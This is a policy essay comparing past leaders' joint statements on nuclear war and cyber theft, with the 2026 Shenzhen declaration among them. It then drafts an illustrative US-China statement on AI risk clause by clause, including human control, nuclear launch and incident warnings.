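Four earlier short, non-binding statements by leaders on shared dangers give some idea of what such texts can do. Three contain the same sentence about nuclear war. A disarmament treaty followed the first, an invasion followed the second, and very little has followed the third so far, so the wording alone can't explain the results. The fourth concerns cyber theft and is unusual because a private company was already counting instances of the behaviour that the leaders promised to stop.

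### Reagan and Gorbachev, Geneva, November 1985

US President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva from 19 to 21 November 1985, in the first US-Soviet summit in six years. In their joint statement, they agreed "that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reagan Library, 1985). They also stressed the importance of preventing any war between their countries, nuclear or conventional, and promised not to seek military superiority.

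The sentence was Reagan's. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* traces the idea to an address he gave in 1982, and Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, notes that he used the words in his 1984 State of the Union address. The Russian version differs slightly, saying that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody must ever "unleash" one, which emphasizes starting a war more than fighting it. Neither government seems to have minded the difference.

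The rest of the statement took longer to settle. At dinner on 20 November the two delegations still disagreed over the documents, and Gorbachev said he had told his people to resolve the remaining difficulties. Rozanne Ridgway, the American assistant secretary of state for Europe, and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh of the Soviet foreign ministry then negotiated through the night. Secretary of State George Shultz recalled in his memoirs that they finished at about six in the morning, hours before the leaders presented the text. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, which gives this account, reports that the State Department's historians found no formal record of the session, so it is unclear who put Reagan's sentence into the draft.

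That sentence was a small part of a long document. The leaders told their negotiators to speed up the talks on nuclear and space weapons that the two governments had agreed to in January. They called for early progress on a 50% cut in nuclear arms and an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles. They asked experts to study centres for reducing nuclear risk. Their foreign ministers would meet regularly, and each leader accepted an invitation to visit the other's country. The responsible agencies had to draw up programmes for scientific and cultural exchanges, which the leaders would review at their next meeting. The document also recorded that "serious differences" remained.

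In his remarks that morning, also published by the Reagan Library, Reagan said the two had agreed to meet again the following year. They met at Reykjavik in October 1986 and discussed eliminating nuclear weapons. They failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile defence, and Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that an agreement on intermediate-range missiles wait for one on missile defence. That September the foreign ministers signed an agreement to set up the risk reduction centres. On 8 December Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them while inspectors from the other side watched.

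The leaders issued another joint statement two days after signing the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement* printed extracts under a headline taken from the Geneva sentence. In the joint statement, the leaders told their negotiators to finish a treaty on long-range weapons, preferably in time to sign it in the first half of 1988. Gorbachev and Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, signed that treaty in July 1991, three years after the target.

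Mint credits the 1985 declaration with helping to create the diplomatic conditions for both treaties. The Geneva meeting as a whole deserves that credit more than the sentence itself does. The two governments had first negotiated on intermediate-range missiles in 1981. NATO began deploying new missiles of its own in Western Europe in 1983, which gave Moscow a strong reason to want a ban, and Gorbachev also needed to reduce the burden of military spending on a weak economy. He would probably have sought an agreement whatever he and Reagan had declared in Geneva.

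It is more plausible to credit the statement with some of the smaller results. It called for experts to study risk reduction centres, and less than two years later the governments agreed to build them. The regular meetings of foreign ministers also mattered, because they gave officials a reason to keep meeting after the failure at Reykjavik.

### The five nuclear powers, January 2022

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, affirmed the same sentence: "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They added that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war, and repeated that they were not aiming theirs at one another or at any other country. They called avoiding war between nuclear-weapon states one of their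 foremost responsibilities.

Diplomats from the five had met for more than a decade to coordinate their positions on the NPT. France chaired the group in late 2021 and hosted a meeting in Paris that December. The treaty's members were due to open a review conference in New York on 4 January 2022, where countries without nuclear weapons were likely to complain about slow disarmament. A joint statement gave the five something to show those countries. The pandemic delayed the conference at the last minute, but the governments published the text anyway. Its central sentence needed little negotiation, since Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had already reaffirmed it when they met in June 2021.

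The five leaders added little to the principle. Each intended to maintain their country's safeguards against unauthorised or accidental use of nuclear weapons, and together they intended to keep looking for diplomatic ways to avoid military confrontation. They did not give any official a task, create a new forum or set a date.

Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later. On 27 February, the fourth day of the war, Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert, and over the following months he and other Russian officials hinted repeatedly that they might use nuclear weapons. The postponed NPT conference met in August 2022 and ended without an agreed document because Russia objected to the draft. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces.

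The statement's literal wording did not forbid any of this, because Russia attacked a country that had no nuclear weapons and did not use its own. The main criticism of the text is that a leader could endorse it while preparing a war that made nuclear use more likely.

Western governments later quoted the statement back to Moscow, and in November 2022 the Russian foreign ministry publicly reaffirmed it. The statement may have made the threats slightly more embarrassing to repeat, but fear of the American response and objections from China and India explain Russia's restraint at least as well.

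When Putin raised the alert, the statement did not require any Russian official to explain the order to the other four governments, and they had no agreed meeting at which to ask about it. A standing mechanism might not have helped much. Biden and Putin had set up a regular dialogue on strategic stability in June 2021, when they endorsed the same sentence, but Washington suspended the dialogue after the invasion. A statement of principle alone gives officials no procedure to use in a crisis, but governments can also suspend a dialogue when officials most need it.

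### Obama and Xi on cyber theft, September 2015

Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced a much narrower promise in Washington on 25 September 2015. They said neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, to give its companies a competitive advantage. The promise did not cover spying for national security. Earlier that year, American officials had disclosed the theft, probably by Chinese hackers, of personnel records on more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. The pledge would not have covered that theft, because the records were useful for intelligence work but had no commercial value to manufacturers.

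The Americans had spent more than a year building pressure. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an executive order that allowed sanctions against foreign hackers and the firms that profited from their work. By late August, newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing such sanctions against Chinese companies, possibly before Xi's state visit. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to Washington about two weeks before the visit, and Meng's delegation negotiated the main terms with American officials. Each government then published the pledge in its own list of the summit's results.

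Along with the statement, the presidents set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, with the US attorney general and secretary of homeland security as co-chairs on the American side. It was to meet before the end of 2015 and twice a year after that. Each government promised to respond promptly when the other asked for help with an investigation, and the ministers would use the dialogue to review how well this worked. The governments would use a hotline to deal with disputes over such requests.

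The ministers met on schedule in December 2015 and again in June and December 2016. Britain obtained a similar promise from China in October 2015, and the G20 leaders endorsed the principle the following month. Under President Donald Trump, a new dialogue on law enforcement and cyber security replaced the ministerial one. The United States and China reaffirmed the 2015 commitments at its first meeting, in October 2017, but the dialogue did not become a regular series.

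*Redline Drawn*, a June 2016 report by the American security company FireEye, is the best-known evidence on whether China kept the promise. It reviewed the activity of 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, FireEye counted 262 successful break-ins by these groups, 182 of them into networks in the United States. The monthly count fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

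The numbers fell by more than 80%, but most of that fall came before the pledge. FireEye dated the marked decline from the middle of 2014, more than a year before the two presidents spoke, so the pledge can't have started it, although it may have helped to keep the numbers down.

One rival explanation is that China would have reduced the break-ins without any American request, because of changes at home. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their scattered hacking units under central control. His campaign against corruption also made it riskier for soldiers to steal secrets for companies on the side. The remaining hacking moved increasingly to the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service.

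American pressure is another possible explanation, and it fits the timing better than the pledge does. The indictments of May 2014 came just before the decline that FireEye observed. If the threat of sanctions produced the rest of the decline, the pledge mainly recorded a concession that Beijing had already decided to make. The pledge would still have been useful, because it publicly defined what the Americans were complaining about and let Xi back down without admitting anything.

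A third possibility is that the hackers became harder to detect. A company can count only the break-ins it detects, and FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks. Its analysts judged that the groups had become more focused and were still getting into corporate networks. Another American security firm, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the announcement, beginning the next day. A few careful thefts can do as much damage as dozens of clumsy ones, so a lower count doesn't prove that China was stealing less.

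American officials later concluded that China had broken the pledge. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese cyber theft for commercial benefit had continued. That November Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a hacking campaign that reached more than 45 American technology companies and government agencies, and alleged that they had worked with the Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said their conduct violated the 2015 pledge. China denied the accusations.

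Most likely, the pledge reinforced a decline that American pressure and Chinese reforms had begun, and its effect lasted a year or two. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war. Washington was imposing tariffs over a long list of complaints, so Beijing could no longer expect to avoid punishment by keeping this one promise.

### Trump, Xi and Putin, Shenzhen, November 2026

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin held the first three-way meeting between the leaders of their countries. Trump and Xi also met separately that day. The three leaders issued a "Declaration toward Peace" with four points. According to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), in the first they commit their countries to reforming the United Nations. In the second they "plan to increase" the supply of refined fuels, but give no quantity. In the third they warn the International Criminal Court, which has issued an arrest warrant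 for Putin, not to abuse its jurisdiction. In the fourth they reaffirm "that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

None of the four points mentions AI. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reported that the leaders had also pledged closer cooperation on AI, which may explain some of the confusion in the press, but the published text contains no such pledge. Trump did talk to Xi about AI that day, and he told NBC they had agreed that guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration does not record that conversation, which involved only two of the three leaders. The three also did not extend the Lima promise on nuclear launch decisions to Russia, although a text on nuclear risk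 would have been an obvious place for it.

Little is public about how officials negotiated the declaration. Ozimek found that the three governments' versions differed mainly in the order of the names. The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) puts Trump first and Xi last, and calls Xi "State Chairman", while Xinhua's English text puts Xi first and calls him "President". Such small differences suggest the officials worked from a single draft. They may have agreed easily because the declaration required so little. Putin told reporters afterwards that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

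The promised dialogue is the only new work attached to the nuclear sentence, and the leaders did not set its date, level or format. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said that the three countries would stay in contact at working level. On 20 November Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks on nuclear arms soon, whether with the United States alone or among all three. In Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*, he called the agreed sentence a common denominator that might become a starting point. He also insisted that nuclear risks could not be discussed separately from everything else that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies. Such a broad agenda could eventually include AI, but it would also give each government more reasons to delay.

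Five days later Yuri Ushakov, Putin's foreign policy aide, said that no three-way consultations on nuclear risk were planned yet, although diplomats could arrange them among themselves. Life.ru reported his remarks in *Ушаков: Россия, Китай и США продолжат обсуждать снижение ядерных рисков* (2026).

Critics complained about what the leaders left out. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for weapons limits, called the nuclear sentence positive but told The Korea Times, "We need much more than rhetoric." In Eurasia Review's *The Shenzhen Summit*, the main objection is that a declaration for peace ignored the wars in Ukraine and Iran, which two of the three countries behind it had started. That is a serious charge against the declaration's title, but it is less relevant to the nuclear sentence than the observation in The Straits Times' *Why the world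 faces a new nuclear arms race* that all three countries are still upgrading and expanding their arsenals.

Defenders compare the summit with the situation in February 2026, when New START expired and left the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits. Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* argues that Shenzhen reopened the nuclear conversation, with China taking part for the first time. It suggests judging Shenzhen by whether the G20 summit in Miami in December names negotiators, which is a sensible test because outsiders can check the result. But the claim that a channel now exists is premature, since the three governments have so far only promised one.

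The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls the nuclear language "modest but welcome" and proposes practical steps that could follow. One is a three-way agreement to give notice of missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China, but the United States and China don't have one with each other. China is the hardest of the three to persuade. It has long argued that the United States and Russia should reduce their far larger arsenals first. It also held one round of nuclear consultations with the United States in November 2023 and then suspended them, citing US arms sales to Taiwan.

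It is too early to credit the declaration with any change in conduct. Its sentence on nuclear weapons repeats what all three governments had already endorsed in 2022. China accepted the words "will conduct a dialogue" in a text with the United States and Russia, which is a small advance, but its value depends on whether the governments schedule a meeting.

### Comparing the four

Four features, shown in the table, help explain why the results differed: whether each text called for a specific act, whether it assigned the work to a named body, whether it set a date, and whether either side faced pressure from outside the text.

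| Statement | Specific act | Named body | Date | Pressure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1985 | Faster arms talks, with two priorities; a study of risk reduction centres | Existing arms negotiators; regular meetings of foreign ministers | None in the text; Reagan announced a meeting for 1986 | NATO missiles in Europe, Soviet economic weakness | Risk reduction centres and the INF Treaty, within about two years |
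| Five powers, 2022 | None | None | None | Complaints from countries without nuclear weapons | Invasion of Ukraine and nuclear threats |
| Obama and Xi, 2015 | End state-backed theft of trade secrets for commercial gain | Ministerial dialogue, with American co-chairs named by office | First meeting by the end of 2015, then two a year | Indictments and the threat of sanctions | Fewer detected break-ins, then US findings of violation |
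| Shenzhen, 2026 | Hold a nuclear dialogue | None | None | Little that is visible | No three-way talks planned as of 25 November |

The two statements with named bodies and strong pressure preceded changes that outsiders could observe. Four cases are too few to prove much, and the features are not independent. Governments that already want a result are more willing to name officials and fix dates, so some of what follows a detailed text comes from that existing intent rather than from the text itself.

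Target dates seem to matter less for the final result than for meetings. The treaty on long-range weapons missed its target by three years, and Gorbachev visited Washington a year later than Reagan had expected, but negotiators finished the work because they had a forum and a reason to continue. The ministers' first session on cyber theft had a deadline, so a failure to hold it would have been obvious by January 2016, whereas nobody can yet call the Shenzhen dialogue late.

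The September 2026 texts on AI fall between these cases because they specify an act and a date but name no officials. Pressure is the hardest part to supply because drafters cannot write it into a joint text. In 2015 Xi could see what Chinese companies stood to lose if he refused. Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet explained what it would do if the other kept quiet about a serious AI incident.

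## Drafting the statement clause by clause

A statement of about 200 words has room for eight short clauses. Leaders can use them to recognise a shared risk, state a principle, accept one specific restraint, promise to warn of serious incidents, name the counterparts, give them tasks with deadlines, protect each side's position in other disputes, and set a date to review progress.

Drafters can test each clause by asking whether both leaders can sign it without conceding a point they dispute elsewhere, whether an outsider could tell if it were breached, and whether it requires someone to act by a set date. Very few clauses pass all three tests, and a statement of principle usually passes only the first. Such a statement is acceptable as long as other clauses in the same text give officials work to do.

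### What others have proposed

Scientists have concentrated on the restraint. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between prominent Chinese and Western researchers, produced a list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Under these, among other things, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, the participants asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they asked for red lines that others could verify. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on such limits, with enforcement, by the end of 2026.

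Most of these limits apply to what companies build, so they are hard to put in a leaders' text. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that in the United States competing private firms, not the government, drive AI development. Trump would need the kind of rule he has said he opposes to promise that no American laboratory will build a self-improving system. ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports that he and Xi have both resisted calls from parts of the US technology industry to slow down. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, published just before the Washington summit, Campbell (2026) considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

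American think tanks have mostly proposed something of that size. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose a modest exchange of technical practice that requires no negotiation. They would limit it to cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a process that would take at least one to two years and produce several layers: expert bodies comparing evaluations, political oversight, and narrow confidence-building measures that start with cyber security and biological misuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* prioritizes loss of control and offers a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signs of it.

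Sceptics would include fewer commitments in the statement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models. Someone who accepts this would support a promise to exchange warnings but oppose any clause that might slow American laboratories.

Chinese experts also favour a short list. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests exchanges on safety evaluation, scenario exercises, talks on terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. Her list has much in common with the American ones, and most of it could go into a clause on first tasks.

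Nobody seems to have published a proposal that combines a very short leaders' text with designated counterparts. MacCarthy and Schonander come close on the counterparts. They want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts, because the 2024 Geneva meeting stalled when the two sides' political and technical people did not match.

### Eight clauses in three strengths

The wordings below are illustrations, and their dates assume that the two presidents sign at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026.

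| Clause | Weak | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared risk | "AI brings benefits and risks." | "AI accidents, and misuse by criminals or terrorists, can seriously harm both countries." | "Each country is responsible for preventing its AI systems from harming the other." |
| 2. Principle | "AI should remain under human control." | "People must remain able to direct, stop and overrule AI systems." | "A person will approve every use of force by an AI system." |
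| 3. Restraint | "People will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons." | "No AI system will authorise or launch a nuclear weapon, and people will check any AI warning of attack before a leader acts on it." | "Neither country will use AI in nuclear command, control or communications." |
| 4. Warning | "The two sides will communicate about AI incidents." | "Each will promptly warn the other of an AI incident that could seriously harm it." | "Each will give warning within 24 hours, and will require its developers to report such incidents to it." |
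| 5. Counterparts | "The relevant departments will stay in contact." | "The Treasury Secretary and a Vice-Premier will lead the work." | "They will lead the work, each with a technical deputy." |
| 6. Tasks and dates | "Officials will meet at an appropriate time." | "They will meet by 31 January 2027." | "They will exchange contacts by 31 December 2026 and announce a test of the line by 31 March 2027." |
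| 7. Other disputes | "The two sides will manage their differences." | "This statement changes neither side's position on any other subject." | "Neither side will suspend warnings because of another dispute." |
| 8. Review | "The leaders will stay in touch." | "The leaders will review progress when they next meet." | "The leaders will review progress by 30 September 2027 and publish which tasks are complete." |

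### The shared risk and the name of the technology

The weak wording of the first clause resembles the September texts and commits nobody to anything. The middle wording doesn't require action either, but a government that has signed it can't easily refuse later to discuss accidents or terrorist misuse. Both sides have already said much of it separately. In May, Bessent wanted the talks to keep models away from non-state groups, Semafor reported. In September, Xi said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to China's readout as reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) also published a text in which American and Chinese delegates to an unofficial dialogue recognised "systemic risks that no single country can address alone".

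The strong wording would make each government responsible for its own AI systems. White House lawyers would probably object that it invites a claim for damages whenever an American model gets into a Chinese network. Beijing would worry similarly about models that Chinese companies publish for anyone to download.

China may also want a sentence on development and governance. In May its foreign ministry said that the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September a spokesman added that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The same month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan,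 *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The clause works without the word "governance", so drafters should leave it out.

The name of the technology is harder to avoid. When reporters asked about the American term, "super intelligence" (SI), in September, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint. The reply was polite but did not accept the term. The simplest solution is to use "SI" in the English version and *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, in the Chinese version, with a sentence stating that the two terms mean the same thing. Each leader keeps his own term, and neither government can use the difference to narrow the agreement.

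The Chinese word *anquan* causes a less obvious problem because it means both "safety" and "security". An American official might take "AI safety risks" to mean faulty systems, while a Chinese official could include foreign spying or politically unwelcome content. The middle wording avoids this dispute by describing the harm.

### Human control and "major" military operations

Both presidents could sign the weak wording of the second clause now. Xi already uses it, and in November Bessent spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik. His phrase is close to the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But human judgment doesn't guarantee human control. A commander who decides in the morning where a drone may find and attack targets has exercised judgment, even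 if he has no control over the drone by the afternoon.

The middle wording therefore defines control as the ability to direct, stop and overrule. A government that signs it should make sure somebody can shut down each system it runs and knows how. Beijing would find this easy to accept, since Chinese policy documents have called for "controllable" AI for years. The White House might hesitate over "must", which could look like a rule for American companies.

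The strong wording requires a person to approve every use of force, and both armed forces would resist it. A warship's defences may have to shoot down a missile faster than an officer can approve each shot. The Chinese military also wants faster decisions, and Chinese diplomats have protected its freedom to develop autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that few real weapons fit the definition. Among other things, a weapon had to be impossible to switch off once started.

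Journalists and officials often treat "human control" and "human in the loop" as the same promise. TechRadar summarised the Shenzhen understanding as a rule that people must "stay in the loop" on major military decisions, but Reuters quoted Bessent as saying that a human being should be "involved". That word is even looser than "in the loop", because it could mean only that an officer read the plan.

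Bessent's "major military operation" is the worst of these phrases to sign, because nobody has said whether size, target or damage makes an operation major. A raid by a dozen drones on an empty radar station might not count. A cyberattack that blacks out a city involves no troops, and an air force officer might not consider it an operation. If leaders want a military clause, they should list the decisions it covers, such as starting hostilities or striking the other country's territory. The armed forces would need months to agree on such a list, so it doesn't belong in a text that two presidents hope to issue in December.

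### One restraint the governments control

Nuclear launch is the best subject for the third clause because the two governments own the weapons and don't need any company's consent. The weak wording repeats the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima, but it would at least put Trump's name to it. The middle wording also covers AI systems used to warn a president of incoming missiles, which the Lima statement left out. Under this wording, each government would have to review its warning procedures and, where necessary, have a person check warnings against a second source.

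Washington could probably accept this clause. In December 2024, Congress made it US policy by law that AI should not weaken the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The Chinese military is likely to be more reluctant, since it says very little about how its warning system works. Chinese negotiators may also ask both sides to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which the United States has never done. That request would tie an otherwise easy clause to an old dispute, so the text should cover only AI.

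The strong wording is too demanding for both countries. Commanders want AI to sort sensor data and find faults in communications. An analysis from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends looking instead for red lines that both countries can accept.

Outsiders could not detect a violation of any of the three wordings. A promise about testing would be easier to check. The two governments could agree not to let developers test the hacking ability of AI agents on machines with open access to the internet. Several of the incidents of 2026 began in tests or training, and victims would see a violation in their logs. But this would impose a rule on American laboratories, which the present administration would almost certainly refuse.

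### The promise to warn

Under the weak wording of the fourth clause, a government only has to answer the telephone. The middle wording requires it to find out about an incident, decide that the other country is at risk, and call. Finding out is harder than it sounds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents. The strong wording includes that requirement. Outsiders could check it because reporting rules are normally public, but the White House would dislike a new duty on companies and might offer voluntary reporting instead.

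Both countries' intelligence agencies would resist the middle wording too, since a warning can reveal how much they know about the other side's networks. Officials will also fear that calling the other side will be taken as an admission of fault. A short sentence stating that a warning is not such an admission would require no concession from either government, and it might determine whether an official makes the call during an incident.

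The parties should leave the notification threshold to the counterparts but choose the word for "incident" carefully. The Chinese *shijian* can cover an accident or a deliberate act, whereas *shigu* means an accident. If the Chinese text used *shigu*, Beijing would have no duty to warn of a criminal gang's attack. According to Stan, the American proposal before the summit was an alert system for incidents that amount to national security threats. That wording might exclude the example Kyle Chan gave VOA, an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, unless officials read "national security" broadly.

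### Counterparts, tasks and dates

The statement should not use the phrase "relevant departments", which is familiar from Chinese official texts, because it doesn't identify whom to call. Most governments have no AI department, as Greer said after the Washington summit, according to ABP Live. China sent officials from five government bodies and a Communist Party office to Geneva, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The American officials came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Any of these bodies may resist a clause that gives the lead to another.

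The middle wording names the offices that already lead the talks, the Treasury and a vice-premier, and commits them to answer for results. Naming the office is better than naming the person, because ministers leave. One drawback is that the Treasury helped draft the November chip restrictions, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, so Chinese officials would meet the same department about warnings and about the controls they most resent. A technical deputy on each side, as in the strong wording, would let the specialists talk separately.

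The sixth clause is the easiest to strengthen. Outsiders can see whether governments keep a promise to meet by a certain date, but the meeting may achieve nothing. Exchanging telephone numbers takes an afternoon, and it is clear whether a test call took place. The strong wording also requires the governments to announce the test, so outsiders can check that it happened without learning anything secret. Chinese officials may dislike deadlines that could embarrass Xi, and American officials may not want to promise a success they can't guarantee. The first tasks should therefore be small enough that a government would have to explain failing to do them.

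### Competition and other disputes

Without the seventh clause, critics in each capital could call the statement a concession. Bessent has said the two countries must reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Greer called advanced chips the "crown jewels" of American technology and said they were not part of the September negotiations. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November chip rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

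The middle wording protects all these positions without listing them. A list would cause problems with or without Taiwan, even though it looks more precise. China treats Taiwan as an internal matter and would object to listing it with tariffs as a "dispute" between two countries. If the list included trade but not Taiwan, somebody would ask why.

The strong wording requires a government to keep warning its rival during a quarrel. Beijing would resist this more than Washington, because suspending talks is one of its usual ways of protesting. It cancelled or suspended eight lines of contact, including military and climate talks, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Some American officials would also like to keep the option of walking away from talks. Both governments might accept the promise if it covers only warnings and leaves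 them free to cancel meetings.

Drafters should leave out slogans from the wider U.S.-China relationship. Both governments used "strategic stability" in May, but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that they meant different things by it and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity would be less useful in an AI statement. The Chinese spokesman has already tied the AI dialogue to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and if those words appeared in the statement, Beijing could argue that chip controls are unfair and therefore release it from the duty to warn.

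### The review date

A calendar date for the leaders' review is safer than "when they next meet," which commits them only if they do meet. A dispute that halts the counterparts' work may also cancel the summit. Xi's staff rarely commit his time far ahead, so the text should let the leaders review progress in writing.

The date should also not fall close to a trade deadline. The two governments have extended their tariff truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A deadline in the same week would tempt both sides to trade concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs. Exchanging contacts by the end of December would complete the first task before the truce expires. By September 2027 the counterparts would have had nine months, long enough to show whether they can work together.

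Both governments will resist publishing the result more than any other part of the clause, because opponents can quote a list of unfinished tasks. But the published result is the only part of the clause that outsiders can use.

### Two languages and the order of names

Each government normally keeps an original that names its own country first, a custom diplomats call the *alternat*. The leaders should follow it and agree in advance on the titles of both originals.

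The verbs need more careful translation. Chinese *ying* can mean "should", but English versions of Chinese laws usually render the closely related *yingdang* as "shall", which sounds binding to an American lawyer. For a planned action, "will" in English and *jiang* in Chinese are clearer. Translators from both sides should compare the two versions line by line before the leaders see them. The leaders should then approve both, so that neither government can later dismiss the other's text as only a translation.

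### An illustrative model statement

No government has proposed or agreed to the following text, which runs to a little over 200 words.

> The Presidents of the United States and China state the following. "SI" in the English text and *rengong zhineng* in the Chinese text have the same meaning.
>
> 1. SI accidents, and misuse of SI by criminals or terrorists, can seriously harm both countries.
>
> 2. People must remain able to direct, stop and overrule SI systems.
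>
> 3. No SI system will authorise or launch a nuclear weapon. People will check any SI warning of nuclear attack before a leader acts on it.
>
> 4. Each country will promptly warn the other of any SI incident that could seriously harm the other and that begins on its own territory or in a system its companies run. A warning is not an admission of fault.
>
> 5. The U.S. Secretary of the Treasury and the Chinese Vice-Premier in charge of bilateral trade talks will lead this work. Each will appoint a technical deputy.
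>
> 6. They will exchange 24-hour contacts by 31 December 2026, agree which incidents require a warning by 28 February 2027, and announce a test of the line by 31 March 2027.
>
> 7. This statement creates no legal obligations and does not change either country's position on any other subject. Neither country will suspend warnings because of another dispute.
>
> 8. By 30 September 2027 the Presidents will review progress, in person or in writing, and publish which tasks are complete.

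The table applies the three questions to each clause.

| Clause | Can both sign? | Would an outsider see a breach? | Must someone act by a date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared risk | Yes, both have said similar things | No | No |
| 2. Human control | Probably, since it sets no rule for individual strikes | Rarely, perhaps after an accident | No |
| 3. Nuclear weapons | First sentence yes, second uncertain | No | No |
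| 4. Warning | Probably, with the threshold left open | Only if the incident becomes public later | Only when an incident happens |
| 5. Counterparts | Yes, if each government picks its own office | Yes, if no deputy appears | No date of its own, but clause 6 needs the offices at work by 31 December |
| 6. Tasks | Probably | Yes, if no announcement comes by 31 March | Yes, three times |
| 7. Other disputes | First sentence yes, second doubtful in Beijing | Yes, if a government announces a suspension | No |
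| 8. Review | Publication is doubtful in both capitals | Yes | Yes |

If time runs short, the negotiators can drop the second sentences of clauses 3 and 7 and still have a useful text. Dropping clause 6 would weaken the text far more, because there would then be no working line for the promised warnings.

The fallback version keeps only the tasks officials must carry out. The two governments could issue it jointly or as parallel texts, each with its own name for the technology.

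> The United States and China will exchange 24-hour contacts for SI incidents by 31 December 2026 and announce a test of the line by 31 March 2027. The U.S. Secretary of the Treasury and the Chinese Vice-Premier in charge of bilateral trade talks are responsible for both tasks. This statement changes neither country's position on any other subject.

This version contains no statement of principle and no commitment to restraint, and it would probably get little press coverage. But setting up a telephone line requires both governments, whereas each can keep repeating its views on human control in its own readouts.

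## Choosing the counterparts

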